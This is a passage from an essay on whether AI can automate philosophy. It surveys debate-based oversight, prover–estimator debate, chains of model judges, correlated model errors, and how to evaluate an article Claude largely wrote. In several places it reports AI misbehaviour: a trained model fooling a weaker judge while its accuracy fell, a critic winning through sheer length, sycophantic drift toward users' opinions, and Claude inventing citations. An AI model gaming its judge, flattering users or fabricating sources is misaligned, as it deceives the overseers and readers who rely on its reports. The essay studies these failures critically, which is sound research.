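Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, in which the model also learned to criticise solutions and the judge read the criticism, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy. But in preliminary runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not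 the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which they admit can keep it from explaining a subtle point.

In all these experiments the researchers had an answer that they kept from the judge. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the 2024 results because the tests had answers that were clearly right or wrong, and many real questions don't. The experiments are good evidence about the parts of a philosophical dispute that are like the tests, such as whether a step is valid or a quotation is genuine. They don't show that a debate about free will would lead its judge to the truth.

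### Debates about moral questions

The same group also tested debate on questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge, arguing both for and against their own views.

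The models won more often when they defended their own view, even though another model that compared their individual arguments rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. Different models judged the debates and the individual arguments, and neither set of judgments shows which arguments were correct.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying is harder. But a model's own view may be false. If most models have learned the same mistake in training, the side defending that mistake will have the advantage.

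The judge also picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever debaters were arguing. That side may usually have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were easy, but the researchers suspect that the judge favored it before reading the arguments. Without an answer key, they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even if both models know the right answer. Suppose Alice wants to convince a judge that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly show with the Miller–Rabin test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of her ten claims is false, but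 neither she nor Bob knows which.

Bob has a one in ten chance of choosing the false claim to attack. If he chooses it, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to choose again. His chance of choosing correctly in all three rounds is one in a thousand. Otherwise he ends up attacking a true claim and loses. In this example the judge could run the test herself, but in a harder case she may have only the debate to go on. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

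Zeno's argument about Achilles was much shorter and caused a similar problem, since people could reject its conclusion long before they could explain the mistake. A judge who required Zeno's opponents to identify the bad step would have had to declare him the winner. A model could produce a 200-step argument for a conclusion about ethics, which readers would have much weaker grounds for rejecting outright.

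### The prover–estimator version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, still divides her case into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains only if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named.

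In the example about prime numbers, Bob gives each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9 and gives no chance to all ten being true. Alice can't tell which claim is false, so she picks one at random and declares 0.9 too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Declaring 0.9 too high would do no better. So dividing a falsehood into claims that nobody can check no longer pays.

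An honest Alice has a new problem, since Bob can cast doubt on a good argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if she can answer all the smaller claims herself and her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each of its claims has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly,

$$P(\text{the overall verdict changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

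A low $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts weaken the whole argument only slightly. For example, suppose two thirds of all studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that a majority did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs all its premises, $\rho$ equals the number of premises, which is its highest possible value, because small doubts about the premises add up.

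The argument about Ann depends on all four of its premises, so its $\rho$ is also 4. But each premise needs support from further claims, and the protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the argument is broken down. With $d = 3$, that is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. Training would have to reliably pick up a reward that small.

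So the method suits some philosophical arguments better than others. The case that dogs feel pain draws on their behaviour, nervous systems, evolutionary history and responses to painkillers, and it still holds if one of these turns out to be weaker evidence than people thought. Arguments about free will, or Gödel's argument for God's existence, tend to fail if a single premise is slightly wrong. Alice needs only one stable way of making her case, but there may not be one for many deductive arguments in philosophy.

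A prover loses if her only arguments depend very precisely on many imprecise claims, even if those arguments are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones. An estimator who keeps answering "not proven" would at least not mislead anyone. They also think people should be suspicious of such arguments, which seems like good advice for philosophers too.

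The guarantee also assumes that the person at the end judges the smallest claims correctly. Her verdict on whether someone may push a stranger in front of a trolley can depend on which example she read first, and the protocol would still count it as correct. The paper's main theorem was also wrong in an earlier version because of how that version defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

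### Philosophers grade models, and models grade their successors

Another way to deal with weak judges is to train better ones. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the escalating ladder plan. Philosophers grade models' work, and developers improve the models until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. The graders are supposed to reward skill in reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The plan depends on four premises:

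1. Judges can recognise philosophy that is better than anything they could write.
2. This stays true as the judges improve.
3. Each generation passes on a standard that rewards good philosophy, rather than something that resembles it.
4. Sufficiently good philosophers find the truth, or at least get closer to it.

The coin example supports premise 1, since many people who would never have thought of it can see that it works. The Google experiment provides some evidence from mathematics too. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own, but with the critic's help it trained a model to solve 75%. Without the critic, the model also surpassed the judge's level, but then declined as it learned to fool the judge. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the true answers. In philosophy, the grades would have kept rising and nobody would have known that the model was getting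 worse.

Great work is also easier to recognise once other people have praised it. In 1879 Frege published the system from which modern logic developed. John Venn, one of the best logicians in Britain, reviewed it the next year and thought it much inferior to George Boole's. A defender of the plan can reply that Frege's work was an enormous advance and that graders only need to recognise work slightly better than their own. That is plausible, but progress in smaller steps takes more of them, which creates more chances for error.

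On premise 2, Bentham's Bulldog grants that the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to produce it, but would be a little surprised if that happened abruptly. For premise 4, the essay compares philosophy with biology: anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true, and people with enough philosophical competence may likewise be able to see that a moral theory is true. But skilled biologists with mistaken views had evidence from fossils, and later genes, to correct them.

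The essay also argues that if philosophical skill were purely formal, people couldn't know as much philosophy as they do, for instance that logical positivism is false. This is a better argument, but its clearest examples are theories that philosophers have rejected. Those examples give less reason to expect that skill alone would be enough to decide between Kant and the utilitarians.

### Ten stages at 95%

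Suppose that each generation of judges has a 0.95 probability of passing on the right standard, provided it received the right standard itself, and that nothing restores the standard once it is lost. After ten generations the probability that it has survived is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

and after twenty it is about 0.36. To be 95% sure of the result after ten stages, each stage would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

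In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) multiply probabilities in the same way to estimate how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one. They estimate a 51.7% chance of success with debate at each step and the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The chance is lower for stronger systems. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven.

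Defenders of the plan can reply that someone would notice a bad standard and repair it. If a check at every stage had a 20% chance of restoring the right standard after it was lost, the probability of having it after ten stages would be about 0.81 instead of 0.60. With a 50% chance, it would be about 0.91. Philosophers could check a sample of each generation's grades or test every new judge on planted errors. But the check has to come from outside the chain, because a model that learned its standard from a bad judge will probably approve of that judge's verdicts.

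They can also reply that a standard can be partly right, and that small errors may cancel out. Random errors do partly cancel. Ten of equal size typically add up to about three times the size of one, since $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. But if every judge slightly prefers longer or more confident essays, all ten errors go in the same direction and add up to ten times the size of one.

The most interesting reply is that philosophers' standards ought to change. They aren't perfect, so a better judge would depart from them somewhere. But a worse judge would also depart from them, and would rate its own standards just as highly. Philosophers could ask a judge to explain the change with a counterexample or an argument that they can follow themselves. If it can't, they have no way of telling whether the judge is better or worse.

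### When models agree

An essay by Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different models as judges and trusting them where they agree. It also describes Carl Shulman's plan to test ways of reasoning on checkable questions first, and again treats agreement between approaches as a sign of truth. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the agreement between accurate models, since they would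 tend to choose the same correct answer even if the key marked it wrong. But if most of the shared errors are real, agreement will become less informative as models improve, which is when a chain of judges would depend on it most.

In a more extreme case, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

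On a yes-or-no question, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism, two models that are both wrong always agree. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence the more often they are wrong on the same questions. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so when they agree they are right about 84% of the time. If both are wrong on 20% of questions, both are right on 60%, and when they agree they are right 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

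Agreement among models is weaker evidence for a philosophical claim than agreement among independent judges, because models are likely to share errors. They learn from much the same books, articles and online discussions, so if most authors in a tradition make the same mistake, the models will tend to repeat it. Developers may also train them on one another's output, or on ratings from people with similar tastes.

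Discussion among judges doesn't always make them more accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of the same model discuss a debate they had read. Judges who were right but outvoted gave up their answer 26% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outvoted switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. On panels of different models the pattern was reversed, at 19% and 26%. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, whereas panels of seven copies got slightly worse. Mixing models therefore helped, even though the models had presumably learned from much of the same text.

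Researchers could make agreement between models more informative by using models that differ more. They could train one model without the literature on free will and see whether it reaches the same view as the others from the arguments alone. Or they could have models debate a question from opposite sides and count how many switch in each direction, as a survey could count philosophers who changed their minds. The count would mean little if the models had already learned from the same texts which side was supposed to win.

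## Whether success on checkable questions carries over to philosophy

A chain of judges has to start with somebody who recognises good philosophy. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of advanced AI, proposes choosing systems by their record in other fields instead. People can check answers in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so developers could learn which ways of reasoning work best there and then apply them to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in an essay for the research group Forethought and considers it arguably the most promising.

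### Shulman's proposal

Developers would build several very capable systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One system might give a lot of weight to intuitions, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The systems could also differ on whether to trust judgements about particular cases more than general principles. Developers would test them all on mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and put philosophical questions to the winners. As an argument:

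1. Some of the systems answer checkable questions more accurately than the others.
2. They do so because their rules are better for finding the truth in general.
3. They follow the same rules when they answer philosophical questions.
4. So their answers to philosophical questions are more likely to be true than the other systems' answers.

The conclusion is only that the system does better in philosophy than its rivals. It could be right about 99% of questions in physics and 30% in philosophy, and still beat rivals that are right about 25% in philosophy. Anyone who wants to act on its philosophical answers needs to know roughly how often they are right, and its record in physics doesn't show that.

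Premise 3 may fail for models like today's. During training that rewarded checkable answers, OLMo 3, one of the small open models in the sycophancy tests, became more likely to adopt its users' opinions.

At least one good example supports premise 2. Someone who has ten slightly inaccurate measurements can always find a complicated curve that passes through all of them, but it will usually predict the eleventh badly because it fits the errors as well as the facts. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they have learned to distrust theories with too many adjustable parts. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, by the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023), applies the lesson to philosophy. A philosopher who adds a clause to her definition of knowledge for every new counterexample may be fitting the definition to some mistaken verdicts. Researchers learned this lesson where they could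 check their predictions, but the reason for it applies wherever some of the data may be wrong.

### Two systems with the same score

People's untrained judgements are reliable about some subjects and unreliable about others. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but many people wrongly expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving. Suppose systems A and B have both learned this and differ only in how they treat judgements about morality. System A treats them as reliable, like judgements about grammar, because people acquire both through years of practice and correction. System B treats them as unreliable, like judgements about motion, because people's opinions don't determine which acts are right, just as they don't determine how a ball moves.

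| Question | System A | System B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2,147,483,647 a prime number? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a ball keep curving after it leaves a curved tube on a flat table? | No | No | No |
| Is "Ann goed home" standard English? | No | No | No |
| May someone push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people? | No | Yes | Nobody can check |

On the last question, system A follows most people's verdict, and system B follows the principle that fewer deaths are better. If the two give the same answers to every checkable question, the test results are equally likely whichever has the better rules, so even a million questions wouldn't change the odds between them.

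A defender of the proposal could make the test harder by having developers keep a whole field out of the training data and see how well each system predicts whether people's untrained judgements about that field are reliable. If the considerations that led A to trust moral judgements usually gave the right result for hidden fields, that would be some reason to trust A about morality. The strength of that reason depends on how closely those fields resemble morality. For example, moral facts may resemble facts about grammar in depending on people's attitudes, but Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody can verify whether they do.

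The essay also suggests combining the views of the best systems to reduce the effect of any one system's peculiarities. But if most of them resemble A, perhaps only because systems like A were easier to build, the combined view will favour A's answer.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but expects very capable systems to have better intuitions than people do. Many human intuitions ignore scale, for example. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and other groups offered about the same to save 20,000 or 200,000. A system without this bias would avoid some moral mistakes, but removing the bias doesn't help anyone choose between A and B, because both already take scale into account and disagree about what else matters.

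### Would intelligence be enough?

Developers may not need to select for philosophical ability. Evolution favoured a general ability to reason, which people later used to do philosophy, even though they had not been selected for that. Bentham's Bulldog argues that training machines for general intelligence might also make them good at philosophy, but is unsure whether it will.

The analogy with human evolution is only as strong as the claim that humans have philosophical knowledge. They probably have some, but the same evolved intelligence produced both Kantians and utilitarians, and at least one of those groups is wrong about what makes acts right. Evolution may also have given people some moral intuitions, such as that we should favor relatives, because having those intuitions helped people have children, whether or not the intuitions were true.

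Bentham's Bulldog also raises the more serious objection that reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with one another. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. They then see five independent results, each four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The results multiply the second scientist's odds by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, from 1:9 to 1,024:9, so she now thinks the hypothesis is more than 99% likely. Two philosophers might start equally far apart on whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's. If both think every fact they learn is equally likely whichever answer is true, they stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however well they reason.

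Bentham's Bulldog considers another possible gap, that a system which has never felt pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. The essay replies that models pick up human intuitions from human texts, and that developers could build conscious systems if consciousness turned out to be necessary. The first reply shows that a model can report what people think about pain, which may be all it needs. The second requires developers to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they would want the systems to answer.

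The essay's more modest prediction is easier to accept. The essay rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, and it predicts that later ones will be better than the best philosophers at finding objections and stating claims precisely. Those later models might disagree about the big questions as much as good philosophers do now.

### Philosophy as one science among others

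Premise 2 is easier to believe if philosophers find things out in much the same way as other researchers. Williamson thinks they do, a view known as anti-exceptionalism. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 centenary series, he distinguishes a narrow sense of "science", which covers only natural science, from a broad sense, which covers any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics and history are sciences in the broad sense, and Williamson thinks philosophy is too, as he did in *Degrees of freedom* (2021).

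Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. For a philosopher, that includes logical proofs, everyday knowledge, hypothetical cases and the findings of other sciences. He has also extended his anti-exceptionalism to ethics, in papers such as *Unexceptional moral knowledge* (2022).

Williamson calls the belief that philosophy is unlike everything else "a somewhat narcissistic delusion", and he has two answers to people who think that only philosophers fail to make progress. The first is that they have the wrong picture of science. Biologists rarely discover laws without exceptions and mostly build better simplified models, much as astronomers treat planets as points. Philosophers do this too when they study uncertainty by imagining a lottery in which every buyer knows how many tickets there are. If they judged themselves by whether their models improve, they might find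 more progress than they expected. The second answer is that fields overlap. Philosophers of language and linguists often work on the same questions, so if linguists make progress on them, philosophers do too.

The first answer is more general, but someone still has to judge whether a new model of knowledge or justice is better than the old one, whereas astronomers can compare their models with the observed positions of the planets. The second answer covers only the overlapping questions, which are often the ones where linguists can collect data.

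*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, applies Williamson's view of philosophy to AI. The post argues that if AI systems can automate the natural and formal sciences, they should be able to automate philosophy, because the methods overlap. It also argues that progress in philosophy comes from thousands of small contributions, which many copies of a model could make at the same time. The post's author thinks Williamson's view is worth spreading but probably wrong.

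Even if Williamson is right, the conclusion about AI doesn't follow. On the post's account, he holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. But those sciences differ a lot, and some are much easier to automate than others. A model that writes proofs can submit thousands of attempts a day to the proof checker Lean, while a model that writes history has no comparable way to check its work. If philosophy is as different from mathematics as history is, success in mathematics may not carry over to it. Small contributions also add up to progress only if someone removes the wrong ones.

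### The machine that may always change its answer

The post contrasts Williamson with Wei Dai, who is known for his work in cryptography and has written about the nature of philosophy since 2010. Dai thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both.

A reply under the April post gives the main evidence for this. Logic and set theory describe, if imperfectly, what mathematicians do. For science there is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every computer program that would have produced the data so far and gives each program $p$ the weight

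$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, so simple explanations dominate until new data rule them out. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, but it states exactly what an ideal predictor would do. According to the reply, nothing remotely similar exists for philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also treats the lack of a precise definition as the main obstacle to automating philosophy, and proposes a tentative one.

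In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compares philosophy to a kind of machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program solves a problem by printing an answer and stopping, but this machine can change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right, even if it keeps running forever.

Such a machine can find out whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this for every case. The machine prints "no" and starts running the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But someone who reads "no" after a year can't tell whether that answer is final or the program will stop later.

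Dai thinks philosophers are in the same position. They keep revising their views in response to new arguments, and even if they reach the right answer, they won't know they have finished. A mathematician can end a dispute with a proof, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would end every dispute in philosophy. The comparison may even be too favorable to philosophers, because the machine succeeds only if it stops changing its answer, and a field in which old theories keep coming back might never do that.

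If Dai is right, copying human philosophers is risky. A model could match everything they have written so far and still reach different final answers, just as A and B match on every question anyone has checked. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating ideas, and changes in the thinker that affect both. Developers might train a model to evaluate ideas and then search for the ones it rates highest, but Dai doubts that this is safe. A model would have few examples from which to learn to propose important new ideas, and nobody can observe the changes inside the thinker.

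Dai also describes philosophy as what people do when their usual methods don't fit a new kind of question. People notice that they are confused, whereas machine learning systems, he wrote in 2019, extrapolate more or less at random. Current models handle unfamiliar questions far better than that. But Shulman's proposal requires a system to answer a different kind of question from those it was tested on, and Dai expects systems to have trouble doing that.

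### What each side can say to the other

The reply under the April post ends with a challenge to Williamson. If philosophy is just another science, why have people had so much more success formalising mathematics and natural science, making progress in them, and improving AI systems' performance in them?

An anti-exceptionalist can answer that good methods usually come before a theory of them. Euclid proved theorems more than two thousand years before Frege developed modern logic, and Newton made good predictions without a theory of ideal prediction. Historians still have no formal theory of history, yet they know a great deal about the Battle of Gettysburg. So philosophers may have good methods that nobody has formalised, and a model might learn them from examples, as students do.

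Dai's side can reply that Newton didn't need a formal theory because he could compare his predictions with the sky, and historians can look for another document. Philosophers usually have neither a formal theory nor an independent check. Williamson himself doesn't claim that they correct their mistakes as reliably as scientists do. The Conversation's *Philosophy versus science versus politics* reports that he doubts good arguments drive out bad ones in philosophy, because philosophers often badly want a particular answer to be right.

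Questions tend to leave philosophy once researchers find a reliable method for answering them. Anti-exceptionalists can use this to explain philosophy's apparent lack of progress, but their opponents can use it too, because the questions that remain are those on which the known methods haven't worked. A system's success with those methods is then a poor guide to how it will do on the remaining questions.

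Dai's own experience is weaker evidence. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he writes that he isn't making much progress alone and that virtually nobody else is interested, but a problem that hardly anyone has worked on may be easier than it looks. He has also remarked that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and careful but not particularly good at philosophy. If he is right, that counts against premise 2, though the remark relies on his own judgement of who is good at philosophy.

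A commenter under the 2023 post argued that people reason badly in long abstract chains unless they regularly test their conclusions against reality. He expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would help with and who had ever succeeded this way. The commenter replied that dealing with the real world had helped him understand his values and make better decisions. His reply is plausible, but a company's success doesn't show that its founder's values are right.

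### Strohmaier's case for AI-driven philosophy

In *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026) predicts that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research, and that philosophers will therefore need much more money for computing. He doesn't deny that models write badly or that they dwell on minor technical points, and he says there are no well-documented cases so far of AI solving a philosophical problem. But existing systems have disproved an old conjecture in geometry and found a new way to multiply certain matrices, and he thinks this level of inventiveness is already enough for philosophy.

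His main reason is that philosophical questions depend on one another. A question in metaphysics may depend on a theory of meaning, a theory of knowledge or a result in physics, and no philosopher can keep up with all of these. AI systems could search every relevant debate, formalise the published theories and look for counterexamples. With more computing power, they could try more formalisations and cases.

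Developers don't need Shulman's premise 2 for this kind of work, because someone can check each result directly. But more computing helps only as far as the check is reliable. A reader who accepts a small share of bad counterexamples will accept more of them as models produce more. Dependence between fields can also hurt as well as help, because a mistake in the theory of meaning can spread to every result in metaphysics that relies on it.

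Strohmaier considers decision theory one of the most promising areas. Its best-known puzzle, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, shows how much can be checked. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box. It also puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, but leaves the closed box empty if it predicts that she will take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both gives her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

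A program can verify both calculations, and both camps accept them. The camps disagree about which one a rational person should act on. A commenter under the April post was surprised to meet someone who agreed that one-boxers get richer and still defended taking both boxes. Another explained that some people set aside the case of a perfect predictor because, as in the argument about Ann, they think a choice that can be foreseen perfectly isn't free. More computing could produce further variants of the puzzle, some of which might change people's minds, but it can't verify which theory of rational choice is right.

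Where no firm conclusion is available, Strohmaier expects AI to explore thousands of arguments and ways of combining judgements to find out which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. That would be valuable, since a position that fails on its own defenders' assumptions is probably wrong. But several incompatible positions may each reach equilibrium, and then the objection that the starting intuitions may be wrong applies again.

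### Tests with withheld discoveries

Researchers could test premise 2 by training models only on texts from before a certain date and seeing whether they can make later discoveries. Texts up to 1940, for example, contain neither Gettier's cases nor Newcomb's problem. Researchers could give a model trained on those texts a hundred philosophical theories of the time, ask for the best objection to each, and compare its answers with the objections that philosophers later accepted. They could also test it on mathematical and scientific discoveries made after 1940. With enough different models, they could see whether those that do best in mathematics and science also do best in philosophy.

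The benefit of Shulman's selection depends on the correlation $r$ between ability on checkable questions and ability in philosophy. By the same reasoning as for the competition essays, the best of ten systems on checkable questions would be expected to score about $1.54r$ standard deviations above average in philosophy. That is 0.77 if $r = 0.5$, but only 0.15 if $r = 0.1$. The test would estimate $r$ for at least one kind of philosophical work.

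The details would matter a lot:

- The date has to be early enough. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who gets the right time from a stopped clock, which gives away much of Gettier's idea. Old books may also contain modern introductions.
- The instructions must not give the answer away. Someone who asks whether a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge has already done most of Gettier's work. It would be safer to use the same wording for every theory, including theories that survived.
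- Each model should get only one or two attempts per theory, because a list of a thousand objections will probably include the right one.
- There have to be many discoveries. A model that finds 5 out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

A model trained on so little text might also fail because it is weak at everything, so its scores in mathematics and science are needed for comparison. The test would also mostly measure how well the model finds counterexamples and invents puzzles. Coming up with Newcomb's problem would be remarkable, but nobody could mark the model's solution to it.

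Questions with sealed answers would avoid the need for old texts. A philosopher who finds a counterexample to a published theory could deposit it with a journal for a few months while models and other philosophers look for one. The paradox in Zalta's theory of abstract objects would have suited such a test well before Kirchner published it. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a broader test, which would check models of philosophy against human reasoning that researchers had held back and against one another. Dai replied that this could miss whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to include.

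Researchers could also use philosophical questions that scientists have since settled, or partly settled, as with Molyneux's question. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light. Researchers could ask a model trained only on texts up to 1835 for the probability $p$ that people would learn what stars are made of, and score its answer by $(1 - p)^2$, where lower is better. A probability of 0.8 would score 0.04, and 0.5 would score 0.25.

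These questions are a biased sample, because they are the ones scientists could settle by observation. Sorting them by how long they took to settle would give some idea of how much the bias matters. If the systems best at mathematics also did best on questions that took a century to settle, we would have more reason to trust them on open questions. We would have less reason to trust them if their lead shrank on questions that took longer.

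These tests would not separate systems A and B unless they included moral questions. Researchers could ask models trained on texts from before 1750 whether slavery is permissible. A system that relied on the common verdicts of the time might answer yes. Nearly everyone today would rightly mark that wrong, but they would be using their own moral judgement as the answer key.

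## How to evaluate a philosophical article written by a language model

In the summer of 2026, the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article knowing that Claude had written most of it. The journal lists one author, Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong. He supplied the thesis and worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student", according to the introduction to his account on Daily Nous, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. He also narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

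The acknowledgments at the end of the article mention Claude. Svensson's Swedish opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (2026) explains that the article also comes with a report on how its author and Claude worked together. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, wrote in an email that Claude is not named as a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow it.

Goldstein's account drew more than 340 comments. Many critics called the article wordy, complicated and clumsy, and a common complaint about AI in philosophy is that it only puts old ideas into new words. Svensson replies that clumsy prose is nothing new in philosophy and that few philosophers have had a wholly new idea. She is right, but neither the complaints nor her replies bear on whether the article's argument is correct. The discussion quickly moved on to what philosophy is for.

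Goldstein's aim suggests a better test. "My goal is to discover new, important truths," he wrote, in a passage that Linacre quotes. A claim can be new without being true, or true without being important, so an evaluator has to check the three separately. Acceptance by a journal is a single decision that doesn't separate them. It is also weaker evidence than usual in this case because, according to Linacre, the editors also wanted to start a debate about scholarship.

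### Seven steps

An evaluator who wanted more than a yes or no could work through an article like this:

1. Record who did what.
2. Check the citations and quotations.
3. Write out the premises and the inferences.
4. Mark each premise by what could check it: proof, data, a text or intuition.
5. Look for objections.
6. Look for earlier versions of the main claims.
7. State which claims survive.

The comparison with a heavy-handed supervisor doesn't establish how much Goldstein contributed, because some supervisors rewrite every sentence and others only choose the question. Even sympathetic readers describe his case differently. Svensson calls the article entirely AI-written, while the Daily Nous introduction uses the word "mostly". A full record would show who first proposed each main claim, how many drafts Goldstein discarded and which errors he corrected. Dated transcripts would be better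 evidence than his memory. Because he supplied the thesis, the article can't show that Claude can find one worth defending. An evaluator can also use the record to decide which passages to check most closely. Goldstein's corrections show that the drafts contained mistakes, and any others are most likely to be in passages that Claude wrote and he merely approved.

Checking a citation means asking whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the claim. A program can answer the first question, but most problems now involve the other two. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who helps remove machine-written text from Wikipedia, says that invented references are now much rarer because models can retrieve real sources. But citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace", according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using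 AI*. Models also still invent details. A commenter on Daily Nous asked Claude where a couplet from a famous epic came from. Claude named several wrong sources, and when the commenter pointed it to the right poem, it made up the book and line numbers.

Academic journals have had similar disputes. The Prindle Post (2026) discusses an article in *Bioethics* that accuses a paper in another ethics journal of "citation fiction" and proposes that editors check references before publication. An editor with little time could check a random sample of the references. If 6 of 60 are bad, a sample of 20 has about a 92% chance of including at least one bad reference, and if it does, the editor can check the rest. For Goldstein's article, an editor should start with the references that Claude supplied.

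For the third step, two people should reconstruct the argument separately and then compare their versions. Where the versions differ, it is safer to evaluate both readings than to ask Goldstein or Claude which one was meant. Goldstein can explain what he took a sentence to mean when he approved it, but Claude may have produced it from a context that suggested something else. If asked afterwards, Claude may accept whichever reading the questioner seems to prefer. Once the premises are explicit, a proof assistant can check the deductive steps.

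The remaining steps are the same for any thesis, so the longer argument about Ann can serve as an example. If a model submitted an article defending that argument, the fourth step would produce a table like this one.

| Claim | What could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Proof | Correct |
| If determinism is true, the past and the laws entail that Ann signs | Proof, from the definition of determinism | Correct |
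| Ann has no choice about the past and the laws | Intuition | Disputed |
| If she has no choice about certain facts, she has no choice about what they entail | Intuition about cases | Fails for facts taken separately |
| Nobody acts freely who has no choice about the action | Intuition | Disputed |
| McKay and Johnson published the coin example in 1996 | A text | Correct |
| Most philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism | Data | 59% in the 2009 survey |

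The argument depends on the two disputed claims and the failed one. A referee who checked only the easily checked claims would find four correct ones and might be impressed. A model can add many accurate dates and survey results without making the conclusion more probable, so the evaluator should also note which claims the conclusion depends on.

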